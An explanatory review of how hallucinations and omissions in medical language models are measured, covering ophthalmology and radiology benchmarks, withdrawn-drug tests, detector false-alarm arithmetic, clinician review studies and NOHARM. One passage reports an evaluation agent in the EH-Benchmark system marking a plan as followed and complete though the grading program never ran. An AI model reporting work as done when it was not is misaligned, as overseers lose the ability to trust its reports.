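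It is hard to tell how many ophthalmology studies count hallucinations. Zhang and colleagues sorted the 187 studies in their review by eight qualities that researchers measured, and hallucination was not one of them. The closest was factuality, which covers agreement with medical consensus and the correctness of cited sources. Sixty-nine of the studies measured only one quality, usually accuracy. When a study scores only accuracy, an invented drug, an outdated dose and a missing warning can all get the same low mark.

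Studies that report a hallucination rate may count different things. *AI in conjunctivitis research* defines it as the share of a model's references that are fake or inaccurate, whereas the EyeGPT team counted whole answers with low accuracy ratings, so the two rates can't be compared.

Even diagnostic accuracy, which is simpler to define, varied too much between studies to summarise. Zhang and colleagues combined 28 evaluations and found an average accuracy of 59.4%, but nearly all the variation (94.5%) reflected real differences between the evaluations rather than chance. GPT-3.5 scored higher than GPT-4 (64.9% against 55.9%), probably because one study tested GPT-4 alone on 422 unusually hard cases. Only four of the 187 studies took place in real clinics, and none of those was a randomised trial.

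### EH-Benchmark: images of the eye

Some questions, such as how many haemorrhages a patient's retina has, can be answered from an image but not from a textbook. In *EH-Benchmark*, Pan, Bai and colleagues (2025) turned 12 public collections of eye images into 26,430 multiple-choice questions and added 806 from more than 200 published case reports. The images are color photographs of the retina and optical coherence tomography (OCT) scans, which show the retina's layers in cross-section.

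The image questions test for errors in the number of lesions, the category or position of a lesion or structure, the diagnosis, and the stage of disease. The case-report questions test reasoning from the patient's history and images together. They cover specific findings, the disease those findings indicate, and treatment and its results.

Pan and colleagues also built a system around GPT-4.1 to reduce these errors. It works in three stages:

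1. A retrieval agent searches ophthalmology websites for background on the question.
2. A decision agent chooses specialised image programs and runs them in order. These programs can classify diseases, mark lesions, outline parts of the eye and grade diabetic retinopathy (damage to the retina from diabetes).
3. An evaluation agent checks whether the results are correct, complete and in line with the plan, and repeats steps if necessary.

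They compared it with 14 models working alone, three of them medical. Position, number and stage scores are accuracy. The others are F1.

| Error tested | GPT-4.1 alone | Best single model | Agent system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category | 0.069 | 0.195 (MedGemma 4B) | 0.787 |
| Position | 0.587 | 0.628 (GPT-4o) | 0.633 |
| Number | 0.367 | 0.533 (DeepSeek-V3 and LLaVA 13B) | 0.480 |
| Diagnosis | 0.281 | 0.499 (InternVL3 8B) | 0.662 |
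| Stage | 0.488 | 0.488 (GPT-4.1) | 0.530 |
| Case reports: findings | 0.651 | 0.651 (GPT-4.1) | 0.700 |
| Case reports: disease | 0.896 | 0.896 (GPT-4.1) | 0.885 |
| Case reports: treatment | 0.921 | 0.921 (GPT-4.1) | 0.919 |

The agent system was much better at recognising lesions and structures and at naming diseases, but barely better than GPT-4o at locating things. Four single models beat it at counting. Pan and colleagues report a 2.35-fold improvement over GPT-4o in diagnosis, but that ratio matches the figures for GPT-4.1, and the improvement over GPT-4o was 3.4-fold.

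The image programs probably account for most of the gain on image questions. With only the retrieval step, GPT-4.1's accuracy fell slightly on position and stage and by more on number. An article about diabetic retinopathy doesn't show where the haemorrhages are in a particular photograph. A program that marks them gives the language model a measurement to check its answer against. CEBaG and MAGIC don't provide one, because they examine only the model's own calculations. The reported gain could be too high if the image programs were trained on the same public collections that supplied the questions.

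On the case reports, the system did no better than GPT-4.1 on two of the three kinds of question. The paper reports gains of more than 20% over GPT-4o, an older model than the one inside the system. GPT-4.1 also scored higher than all three medical models at every level, although Pan and colleagues conclude that medical models had a substantial advantage over general ones on these questions.

A printed example shows a weakness in the final check. The question was about a key feature of an early stage of diabetic retinopathy, and the retrieval agent found the answer on a website. The decision agent chose a program to grade the image, but according to the log, the program did not run. The evaluation agent still marked the plan as followed and the result as complete. The final answer was right, so a score based on answers would not reveal the failed step.

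### Why a wrong choice may not be an invention

Pan and colleagues define a visual hallucination as an explanation that mentions features the image does not contain. However, their test doesn't score explanations, as the software reads only the letter of the option the model chose.

A model can choose the wrong letter for several reasons. It may miscount real lesions, choosing "five" when the photograph shows seven haemorrhages, which is a different error from describing haemorrhages in a healthy retina. It may also guess, because the agent system's instructions allow only a letter from A to E as the final output. A doctor shown a blurred photograph could ask for another one.

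Some of the scores suggest problems other than hallucination. GPT-4.1 had an F1 of 0.069 on the category questions, where guessing among five options should give about 0.2. The wording of the questions or the way the software matched answers may explain this. DeepSeek-V3, a text-only model, tied for first at counting lesions, so a model may be able to answer many of the counting questions without seeing the image.

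The reverse problem is that a right letter can come with an invented explanation, as in the study of ChatGPT-4 and Gemini.

In a separate test of 1,250 questions, Pan and colleagues gave partial credit for near misses. The correct option earned 4 points, and the others earned 3 to 0 depending on how close they were in meaning to the correct one. A version of the agent system built on a smaller model, Qwen2.5 32B, scored 4,154 out of 5,000, compared with 2,465 for that model alone. This scoring distinguishes a slightly wrong stage from an unrelated disease, but it doesn't assess the explanation.

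To measure directly whether a model invents findings, researchers would ask it to describe an image freely and check each finding against the image. The system in *HalluciGuard-eye* (Wu, Ai and Wu, 2026) comes closer to this. One part compares each piece of a generated description with the photograph, and another compares it with a network of 156,294 medical relationships, such as which lesions occur in which disease, drawn from guidelines and research papers. The network can reveal that a lesion doesn't fit a diagnosis, but checking whether the patient has the lesion requires the photograph.

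Wu and colleagues report 42.2% fewer hallucinations than with leading medical models. In a test on a group of patients followed over four years, the rate of serious hallucinations was still 8.5%. In a sample of 500 relationships from the network, 92.4% of those the software extracted were correct, so if the sample is representative, about 12,000 of the network's 156,294 relationships are wrong.

A newer test, *Can Multimodal Large Language Models Understand OCT?* (2026), covers only OCT scans. It tests identifying a structure separately from interpreting it and reasoning about the patient, which would help show whether a wrong diagnosis began with a misread scan.

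### Radiology: the scan and the report

In May 2024, Google researchers published a paper on Med-Gemini, a family of medical models. According to Futurism's *Heads, Shoulders, Knees, and Basilar Ganglia*, one example in the paper was a head scan report that mentioned an "old left basilar ganglia infarct". An infarct is tissue that has died from lack of blood. The brain has no basilar ganglia. It has basal ganglia, which are clusters of nerve cells deep inside it, and a basilar artery, which supplies the brainstem.

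The error stood for more than a year, until the neurologist Bryan Moore noticed it. Google first edited its blog post without saying so and later called the error a typo, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1164*. *Advancing medical AI with Med-Gemini* (Corrado and Barral, 2024), the post in question, now says that "basilar" is a common mis-transcription of "basal" that the model learned from its training data, and that the meaning of the report is unchanged.

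That explanation is plausible, and a radiologist would probably guess the intended meaning. But The Verge's account in the AI Incident Database points out that a doctor could also take the phrase to mean the basilar artery, and that problems in the two places usually need very different treatment.

In this case, searching a standard list of anatomical terms would have caught the phrase. Comparing the report with other radiology reports might not have caught it, because some of them contain the same mistake. Repeated sampling could also fail if the model always uses the wrong term.

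A radiologist's report can also be an imperfect standard because it omits real findings. According to Corrado and Barral, the same Med-Gemini report correctly included a finding that the original radiologist had missed. A detector that treated the radiologist's report as the truth would have flagged that finding as a hallucination.

*Visual Large Language Models in Radiology* (2026) reports hallucinations in 1,875 of 2,520 assessments (74.4%) of real X-rays, CT and MRI scans. The rate ranged from 51.7% for Gemini 2.0 to 82.8% for Perplexity. All the hallucinations involved made-up findings, even though the models misidentified the type of scan or part of the body in only 4.6% of assessments.

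Giving the models the patient's clinical details lowered the rate from 81.4% to 67.4%. (The paper also gives the first figure as 83.5%, but its count of 1,026 out of 1,260 works out to 81.4%.) The models may not have read the scans any better, since a model told that a patient has a fever and a cough can guess pneumonia without using the image.

### ClinHallu: finding where the reasoning failed

*ClinHallu* tries to find the step where an error began. It has 7,031 questions from four collections of medical images, including radiology and pathology images. The model first describes the image, then states the relevant medical knowledge, then combines the two to answer. For instance, it might describe the fluid in a brain scan as bright, state that fluid is bright in one type of MRI and dark in another, and identify the scan as the first type.

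A second model compares each step with a reference version. The researchers also replace one of the first model's steps with its reference version and have that model continue from there. If the final answer changes from wrong to right, the replaced step probably caused the error. The table gives averages for 11 models on two of the collections.

| | VQA-RAD (radiology) | MedXpertQA (harder questions) |
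|---|---|---|
| Errors in describing the image | 42.9% | 60.8% |
| Errors in medical knowledge | 13.7% | 43.1% |
| Gain in accuracy from a correct description | 15.5 points | 13.8 points |
| Gain in accuracy from correct knowledge | 4.6 points | 33.4 points |

On MedXpertQA, image-description errors were more common than knowledge errors, but correcting the knowledge errors helped far more. The most common type of error is therefore not always the one that leads to a wrong answer. On VQA-RAD, Qwen3-VL-32B answered 78.6% of questions correctly but made errors in 47.8% of its image descriptions, so at least 26% of its responses combined a right answer with a faulty description.

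The gains are probably overstated, because a reference step can reveal the answer. A model given the rule about bright and dark fluid has little left to work out. Replacement also caused errors on MedXpertQA, where giving the models the reference description turned 22% of their previously right answers into wrong ones.

The reference steps are a further weakness. Another language model, Qwen3.5-Plus, wrote them, and the automatic filter checked only their format and whether they supported the correct answer, not whether the description matched the image. If the reference mentions a lesion that isn't there, a model that correctly leaves it out could count as hallucinating.

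The reference steps may still be useful for training. After the researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on them, its rate of image errors on VQA-RAD fell from 32.3% to 22.6%. Training on final answers alone lowered it only to 28.2%, although accuracy was almost the same (82.8% compared with 83.7%).

### Oncology: treatment guidelines

Cancer specialists can check a model's advice for guideline concordance, meaning whether a current guideline accepts the recommended treatment. This is more consistent than asking one doctor, but a guideline often accepts several treatments. For example, a man with low-risk prostate cancer may be offered monitoring, surgery or radiotherapy. Three models could each recommend a different one and all be concordant, even if one cited an invented trial to support its choice.

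Advice that departs from a guideline is not always wrong. A frail patient, or one whose cancer has returned after standard treatment, may need something that the guideline doesn't cover. Dinç and colleagues gave GPT-5 complex cases that had no single standard of care to compare its advice with. Measuring agreement with guidelines is therefore most useful for routine cases, where doctors need the least help.

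Language models can also introduce errors into guidelines. If reviewers had missed the 12 studies that GPT invented for a lymphoma guideline, any advice based on them would have passed later concordance checks. Checking the evidence behind a recommendation separately from the recommendation would reduce this risk.

### Drug advice: withdrawn medicines

Drug withdrawals are public record, so they should be easier to check than most facts. A model can still get them wrong because much of its training text may predate the withdrawal. The painkiller rofecoxib, for example, was a common arthritis treatment until its maker withdrew it in 2004 because of its risk to the heart.

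Osama, Amjad and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, wrote 103 multiple-choice questions in which the most plausible answer is a drug that regulators have since withdrawn, banned or given a "black box" warning, the strongest warning on a US drug label. They tested five open models alone and then inside a system of five agents, all run by the same model:

1. A router decides whether the question is medical.
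2. A clinical agent recommends a treatment.
3. An extractor picks out the name of the drug and the condition.
4. An auditor searches the web for bans and withdrawals. If it finds one, the clinical agent tries again, up to three times, or declines to recommend anything.
5. A chat agent handles questions that are not medical.

The table shows how often each model chose the problem drug, and the team's "hallucination error rate", which counts recommendations the team classed as unsafe.

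| Model | Chose the problem drug, alone → with agents | Error rate, alone → with agents |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 97.1% → 34.0% | 99.0% → 37.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 92.2% → 31.1% | 98.1% → 38.8% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 76.7% → 31.1% | 94.2% → 40.8% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 79.6% → 28.2% | 90.3% → 35.9% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 84.5% → 26.2% | 99.0% → 35.9% |

The error rate fell by 53 to 63 percentage points. The abstract gives a reduction of about 53%, which matches only the smallest drop. How often a model chose the problem drug is a better measure than the error rate, which also counts other choices. On at least 17% of the questions, GPT-OSS 120B chose a different option that was counted as an error, though some of those options may have been safe.

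Part of the improvement may have come from different instructions rather than the web search. The models working alone were told to explain why the correct option was correct and to end with its letter, so they had no approved way to decline. The clinical agent was allowed to state that no safe option existed. Osama and colleagues did not test the models alone with that permission, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the auditor.

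The system still chose the problem drug on about 30% of questions. One likely reason is that the auditor checked for bans and withdrawals, while some of the drugs had only a black box warning. Doctors still prescribe many such drugs, including common antidepressants, so recommending one can be correct. Between 14% and 26% of the calls to individual agents also failed. If a question needs four calls and each independently has an 80% chance of success, all four succeed only 41% of the time.

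The test also can't measure false alarms, because declining was the best response to every question. A system that declined to recommend any drug would have had an error rate of zero. A fair test would include an equal number of questions about drugs that are still in use and report how often the system wrongly rejected those drugs.

The team tested commercial models with web search on only a few questions. GPT-5.3 recommended rofecoxib even though its search results mentioned the drug's withdrawal.

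Gemini 3.1 Pro chose oral bromfenac. Regulators no longer allow that form, but ophthalmologists still prescribe bromfenac eye drops. The extractor in the five-agent system passes on only the drug and the condition, so an auditor could confuse the two forms and reject the drops or approve the tablets. A reliable check needs the form, dose and country as well as the drug's name.

Drug advice also needs a good source. *DrugClaw and DrugAudit* (2026) warns that systems with search tools often cite whichever page comes up first instead of the regulator's record. The paper's system, DrugClaw, attaches a list of evidence to each answer, with links to regulatory or peer-reviewed records, so a pharmacist can check the original entry.

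## What detection achieves in clinical use

Even a good detector raises mostly false alarms when few answers are wrong. Suppose a hospital's chatbot gives 1,000 answers, and a detector flags 80% of the wrong ones (its sensitivity) and passes 90% of the right ones (its specificity). The table shows the results if 5% of the answers contain a hallucination and if only 1% do.

| | 5% hallucinated | 1% hallucinated |
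|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers flagged | 40 | 8 |
| Wrong answers missed | 10 | 2 |
| Right answers flagged | 95 | 99 |
| All flags | 135 | 107 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 29.6% | 7.5% |

The chatbot in the last column makes a fifth as many errors, but the detector raises almost as many flags, because most flags come from right answers in both cases. The calculation is simpler with odds:

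odds that a flagged answer is wrong = odds before the check × sensitivity / (1 − specificity)

A flag from this detector multiplies the odds that an answer is wrong by 8, which is its sensitivity (0.8) divided by its false-positive rate (0.1). The odds rise from 1:19 to 8:19 when 5% of answers are wrong, and from 1:99 to 8:99 when 1% are. The specificity would have to be 99.2% for half of the flags to be correct when 1% of answers are wrong.

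Error rates near 1% are realistic for some tasks. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (2025), clinicians checked 12,999 sentences from clinical notes written by language models. They found hallucinations in 1.47% of them and judged 44% of the hallucinations significant, meaning they could affect diagnosis or treatment, according to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*. If the detector above checked those sentences, about 11% of its flags would be correct, and about 5% would identify a significant hallucination.

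People who receive many false alarms tend to stop paying attention to them, a problem called alert fatigue. At an error rate of 1%, a reviewer has to dismiss about 12 false alarms for every real error, and may well dismiss the real one too. Error flags would also compete for attention with the other output of such software, much of which clinicians already ignore. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) reports that 75 healthcare professionals in New York used 19.4% of the replies that a model drafted for them. The software drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that received no response, which added to the work of reviewing.

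A detector with many false alarms can still help a hospital monitor a model. If errors became five times as common, the detector above would flag 13.5% of answers instead of 10.7%, and a hospital could notice that change over many thousands of answers without reviewing each flag. Voluntary reports from staff are a poor substitute. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Yuksel, 2025) describes an assistant that 1,028 people at a European hospital used for 14,910 conversations in five months. Users gave less feedback than in the pilot, so the paper recommends adding automated monitoring.

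### What can follow a flag

A hospital can withhold a flagged answer, have software revise it, or send it to a clinician. The table compares these options using the flags in the example above. It assumes that revision corrects half of the wrong answers but introduces errors into 5% of the right ones. It also assumes that a clinician needs 2.4 minutes per answer, the time clinicians in *VeriFact* needed for a single statement.

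| Response | 5% hallucinated | 1% hallucinated |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold | Stops 40 wrong answers, loses 95 right ones | Stops 8 wrong answers, loses 99 right ones |
| Revise | Corrects 20, spoils about 5 | Corrects 4, spoils about 5 |
| Escalate to a clinician | 5.4 hours, or 8 minutes per error found | 4.3 hours, or 32 minutes per error found |

Withholding an answer is the easiest response for the hospital, but it puts the patient at risk. Someone who asks about sudden loss of vision and gets no reply may wait when they should go to hospital. A standard message with advice on where to get help would reduce this risk.

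Automatic revision can do more harm than good when errors are rare, because nearly all the answers it changes were already right. Its benefits are also uncertain. When Liao and colleagues had models correct their own answers, the models improved only slightly or not at all.

Having a person revise the drafts also takes time. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a study of 146,000 conversations between 10,105 patients and their doctors, which compared the doctors' replies with drafts from six models, including Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT. Shryock's *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one* reports that the drafts often created more editing work than they saved, because they were often too long, left out follow-up questions and included irrelevant or inaccurate details. The researchers' tool measures how closely a draft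 matches what a doctor would write, which is only an indirect measure of editing time.

Escalation takes the most staff time. The times in the table are probably too low, because an answer usually contains several statements. Escalation also works only if the clinician recognises the error.

### What the Mount Sinai study counted

Bodanki, Capone and colleagues at Mount Sinai evaluated a tool that summarises patients' records inside Epic, a widely used record system, and posted their results as a preprint in 2026. They counted small pieces of summaries, each containing one fact. The figure in the title of Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) is a share of those pieces, although the title suggests that about one summary in eight was wrong.

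Researchers collected 706 summaries from 445 hospital encounters and built an automatic detector that splits each summary into individual facts. They developed it on 30 summaries and compared it with doctors' judgements on another 5. The detector flagged 11.79% of the 40,452 facts in the remaining 671 summaries. That is an average of about seven flagged facts per summary, so the share of summaries with at least one flag is probably far above 12%.

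Yesil Science describes the flagged facts as fabricated, but doctors did not check most of them. In the 5 validation summaries, the detector agreed with doctors on 96.95% of 295 facts, or all but 9. If the full set had the same share of disagreements, the true hallucination rate would be about 9% if they were all false alarms and about 15% if they were all missed errors. Five summaries are too few to show how the detector performs on different kinds of patient. The agreement figure is also less impressive than it sounds, because a detector that flagged nothing would agree with doctors on 88% of facts if 12% were hallucinated.

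The tool used an average of 5.8% of the notes available for each patient. Hospital notes repeat one another, so this doesn't mean that 94% of the information was missing. But a detector that checks the facts in a summary can't measure how much the tool left out. When the researchers had the tool write 385 summaries again, only 37.9% of the new summaries had the same meaning as the originals. Two summaries could both be accurate but include different facts, so a method that treats disagreement as a sign of error might wrongly flag many accurate summaries.

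In the accompanying survey, 45.9% of clinicians were comfortable relying on the summaries with little verification. If the average summary really has several unsupported facts, this is better seen as too much trust, although Yesil Science presents it as a lack of trust.

### Whether clinicians catch the errors

Developers and hospitals often rely on a clinician to check a model's output before it reaches a patient. Biro and colleagues tested this in 2025 with 20 primary care doctors from 13 clinics in the Baltimore and Washington area. Each doctor received 18 patient messages with drafted replies, edited the replies as needed and "sent" them. Four of the drafts contained factual errors or harmful omissions.

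In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 doctors missed an average of two-thirds of the four faulty AI-generated drafts. At least 13 doctors missed each faulty draft, and only one doctor corrected all four. Yet 90% of the doctors agreed that the drafts were trustworthy, and 75% agreed that they were safe to use.

These doctors caught about 33% of errors, far below the 80% assumed for the software above. Combining the two doesn't necessarily help. If 50 of 1,000 answers are wrong, doctors who review all 1,000 at this rate will correct about 17. If they review only the flagged answers, they will see 40 of the errors and correct about 13. A flag should make a doctor look harder, especially if it marks the doubtful passage, but the simulation didn't measure how much harder.

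The study was small, and no real patients were at risk. Errors were also unusually common, at 4 drafts in 18. Doctors who see an error once in a hundred drafts may be even less likely to notice it.

A study of real admissions also suggests that reviewers may trust a polished draft too much. *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record-Based Large Language Model* (Small, Austrian and colleagues, 2025) tested a summary tool on 100 general medicine admissions at NYU Langone. Residents (doctors in training) edited a smaller share of the text in the model's summaries than in those written by doctors. Senior doctors then found more inaccuracies in the summaries that began as a model's draft, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Less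 editing is therefore a poor measure of quality, since it can mean either that a draft was good or that reviewers missed its errors. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, October 2026) reported that doctors similarly missed some errors before discharge papers reached patients.

Software can make answers easier to check. Duke's Scout, which searches patients' records, links each claim in its answers to the original note. Gao and colleagues at Duke report that in a randomised trial with 20 participants and 200 prepared cases, people completed tasks 37.6% faster with Scout and were no less accurate. These results don't show how many errors the links helped people catch. The links also don't help people notice information missing from an answer.

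### NOHARM and missing advice

An answer with no false statements can still be dangerous because it leaves something out. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens, using 100 cases in which primary care doctors asked specialists at Stanford for written advice about a patient. The cases cover ten specialties.

The researchers listed 4,249 actions that a doctor might consider in these cases, such as ordering a urine test or starting a particular antibiotic. Three doctors rated each action from 1 to 9 on whether its benefits outweighed its harms.

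| Rating | Meaning | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 7 to 9 | The doctor should do it | Omission, if the answer leaves it out |
| 4 to 6 | Uncertain | None |
| 1 to 3 | The doctor should not do it | Commission, if the answer recommends it |

Ratings of 1 and 9 mark actions where an error could cause severe harm. An error counted as severe only if all three doctors agreed. A language model then compared each answer with the list of actions. Its labels agreed with the doctors' labels (kappa 0.80) about as well as the doctors agreed with each other (kappa 0.78).

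In the current version of NOHARM, from 2026, the researchers focus on 20 language models and four clinical tools that use retrieval. Depending on the system, 2.9% to 24.6% of cases had an error that could cause severe harm. The four clinical tools did not differ significantly from each other and had the lowest rates. Oermann and colleagues found the opposite for two such tools, but they used medical benchmarks rather than requests for advice about a patient. Older reports, such as PPC Land's *Stanford study finds AI medical models make severe clinical errors*, give different figures because they describe the first version, which covered 31 models and had a highest rate of 22.2%.

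More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, which sharply limits what error detectors can achieve. Of 100 severe errors, fewer than 20 would involve recommending something harmful. A detector that caught 80% of those but missed every omission would catch fewer than 16 of the 100.

Most detection methods can't find omissions because they start from what the answer contains. A claim checker has no claim to look up, and semantic entropy is zero if the model leaves out the same step every time. A model judge can look for missing advice, but it needs either a list of what the answer should include or enough medical knowledge to work it out. NOHARM has such lists because 29 doctors worked on its 100 cases, but there won't be one for a new patient.

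Some errors of commission would also escape a fact-checker. In one case, a woman with advanced melanoma had a severe reaction to an infusion of the cancer drug nivolumab and wanted to continue treatment. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended a cautious second attempt, with drugs to prevent a reaction. That plan could endanger her even if every statement about the drugs were true.

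The omission figures call for some caution. The grading was strict, so an action that an answer implied but did not state often counted as missing. Many of the omissions involved counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might arrange without being told. Wu and colleagues present the rates as measures of potential harm on selected cases, not of actual injury to patients, and they assume that a doctor treats the answer as complete advice.

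The researchers also ran a randomised study with 101 doctors. Each doctor wrote plans for six cases: two without AI, two with access to GPT-5.4, and two with any resource they liked. Access to AI improved the plans, but the assisted doctors still scored below the leading models working alone. They often left out good recommendations that GPT-5.4 had given them. If they had added all of its recommendations, their plans would have scored higher than both the ones they actually wrote and GPT-5.4's advice alone.

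This seems to conflict with the simulation by Biro and colleagues, in which doctors accepted too much from the model, but the difference in tasks may explain both results. Doctors who make few changes would let errors in a ready-made draft reach the patient, and would also fail to copy good advice from a chat window into the plan.

A second model can also check for missing advice. Wu and colleagues had models review or combine each other's answers, and reviewing another model's answer worked better than self-review by an average of 2.6 percentage points. The gains depended on having a strong model as the final reviewer, and a poorly chosen group of models could do worse than one model alone.

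### Weighting errors by risk

The number of errors is a poor measure of how dangerous they are. In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (2025), 42% of GPT-4's summaries of 100 emergency visits contained a hallucination and 47% left out relevant information. Yet the average potential for harm was 0.57 on a scale up to 7, and only three errors scored 4 or more, the level at which permanent harm was possible. Allaf and Ozcan found a similar gap between the frequency of errors and their potential for harm in orthodontics.

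One solution is to give serious errors more weight. NOHARM's overall score counts a mild error as 1, a moderate one as 8 and a severe one as 24. The researchers chose these weights because they gave a stable ranking of models, so a severe error doesn't necessarily harm patients 24 times as much as a mild one.

Doshi (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, published in February, proposes a score that needs no doctors. Software searches an answer for words and phrases that could be dangerous if a patient acted on them. They include instructions to start or stop a treatment, warnings not to take something, doses, advice about urgent care, high-risk drugs such as insulin, and overconfident claims. Each phrase has a weight, and the score is:

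risk score = Σ (weight × whether the phrase appears) / (1 + log(1 + number of tokens))

The division keeps long answers from scoring high just because they are long. Doshi also measures relevance as the cosine similarity between question and answer to find risky language that has little to do with the question.

The score doesn't measure whether the advice is right. In one test question, a patient who has had chest tightness and shortness of breath for hours asks whether to wait at home. Suppose a 20-token answer tells the patient to go to the emergency room, a phrase with a weight of 1. With natural logarithms, it scores 1/(1 + ln 21), or about 0.25. Another answer that only says stress often causes such symptoms may contain none of the listed phrases and score 0. The dangerous answer would then rank as safer because it leaves out the urgent advice.

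This problem affects the results. Doshi tested three versions of FLAN-T5, an early Google model, on 200 invented patient questions.

| Model | Treatment instructions | Warnings not to do something | Urgent-care language |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN-T5 small | 13.5% | 27.5% | 0.5% |
| FLAN-T5 base | 2.5% | 7.0% | 2.0% |
| FLAN-T5 large | 31.0% | 3.0% | 33.5% |

The largest model used urgent-care language in a third of its answers, which raises its risk score. But some of the questions described possible emergencies, so the urgent language could mean that the model gave better advice.

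The paper also concludes that standard metrics fail to capture these differences in risk, but it reports no standard metric for the same answers. To test the claim, researchers would need to score the answers for factual accuracy, have doctors rate their potential harm, and check whether the scores and ratings agree. The emergency and orthodontic studies are better evidence that error counts can fail to reflect harm, because people judged the content of the errors.

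*No-Harm-Jury* (November 2026) uses a panel of language models to rate answers on seven kinds of harm, including psychological and economic harm. In NOHARM, doctors rated only medical harm to the patient. A panel of models is cheaper than a panel of doctors, but the models may misjudge harm in the same ways.

Severity can also help a hospital to decide which flags deserve a clinician's time. If a review would catch the error, it is worth doing when:

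probability of an error × harm if nobody catches it > cost of the review

When 1% of answers are wrong, a flagged answer in the opening example has a 7.5% chance of being wrong, so it is worth reviewing if the harm from an error would outweigh the effort of a review by a factor of more than about 13. That is easily true of a possible overdose but probably not of a wrong publication date. Checking doses and urgent-care advice first would reduce alert fatigue with little loss of safety, as long as the software can recognise which answers contain them.

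### Guardrails and the cost of waiting

In *Large language models in ophthalmology*, Naleer and Naleer (2026) argue that rules should be in place before hospitals adopt these models. They describe a junior doctor in a busy glaucoma clinic who uses GPT-4 to write to a patient about a new target for eye pressure. The letter gives a treatment threshold two points below the UK's national guidance, and the doctor sends it unchecked. The authors' main worry is that readers can't see the errors in such fluent text, rather than that models are often wrong. They also give an example of an answer about acute angle-closure glaucoma that omits how urgently the pressure has to come down.

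They call for four measures:

- Hospitals should audit a model's output against clinical standards before adopting it.
- Patients should be told when AI helped to write to them.
- Developers should report performance separately for different demographic groups.
- The law should make clear who is liable when a model's output causes harm.

Until then, they propose that a qualified clinician review and sign every AI-assisted letter or message to a patient. Records should mark AI-assisted text, and staff should report suspected AI errors that contribute to safety incidents.

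Part of their evidence is weak. They write that this kind of failure already happens in clinics, but give no source for the glaucoma letter. They also cite a 2023 analysis that found dangerous errors in answers to eye patients, but the title in their reference list is about hallucinations in scientific writing. Their statement that language models can't access a patient's results is out of date for products that connect to hospital records. The argument for audits doesn't depend on these points. The proposed signature is harder to defend, because doctors in the simulation by Biro and colleagues missed most of the errors in drafts they reviewed. Unless doctors have time and tools for checking, a signature may settle who is responsible but not make the letter safer.

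Wu and colleagues begin the case for using current models with the question "compared with what?" Many patients wait a long time for a specialist, and people make errors too, including many omissions. In NOHARM, doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases, a higher rate than for any model tested. The researchers conclude that doctors "must also consider the harm of maintaining the status quo". They still want explicit safety testing, and describe the harm they found as real and frequent.

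Doing nothing is a weak comparison because most patients who can't see a specialist still see another doctor. Doctors working without AI are a fairer comparison, and they also scored lower than doctors with access to it. But the scores are based on written plans, and a busy doctor may do more for a patient than they write down. A trial that measured patient outcomes would provide stronger evidence.

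Results from hospital documents are mixed. In *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments*, doctors who did not know who had written each one-line summary rated the model's as more accurate, complete and useful than those by physicians. Stanford introduced a tool for discharge summaries in one hospital unit in August 2025. Doctors there reported lower burnout, and feedback included reports of some omissions and inaccuracies but few hallucinations, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *Stanford Researchers Built AI-Enabled Tool for Hospital Discharge Summaries*. A discharge-summary study that Hughes describes for TechTarget concludes that such tools "may be deployed safely" with appropriate guardrails. At NYU Langone, by contrast, the model's summaries contained more errors than the doctors'.

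These studies all concern text that a clinician can correct. Patients who consult a chatbot at home have no such reviewer. Houston (2026) reports in *How accurate are AI chatbots when we ask them a medical question?* that a fifth of the answers from five popular chatbots in one test were "highly problematic". A countersignature rule for hospitals would not protect these patients, so their safety depends more on the model and on any checks the developer runs before the answer appears.
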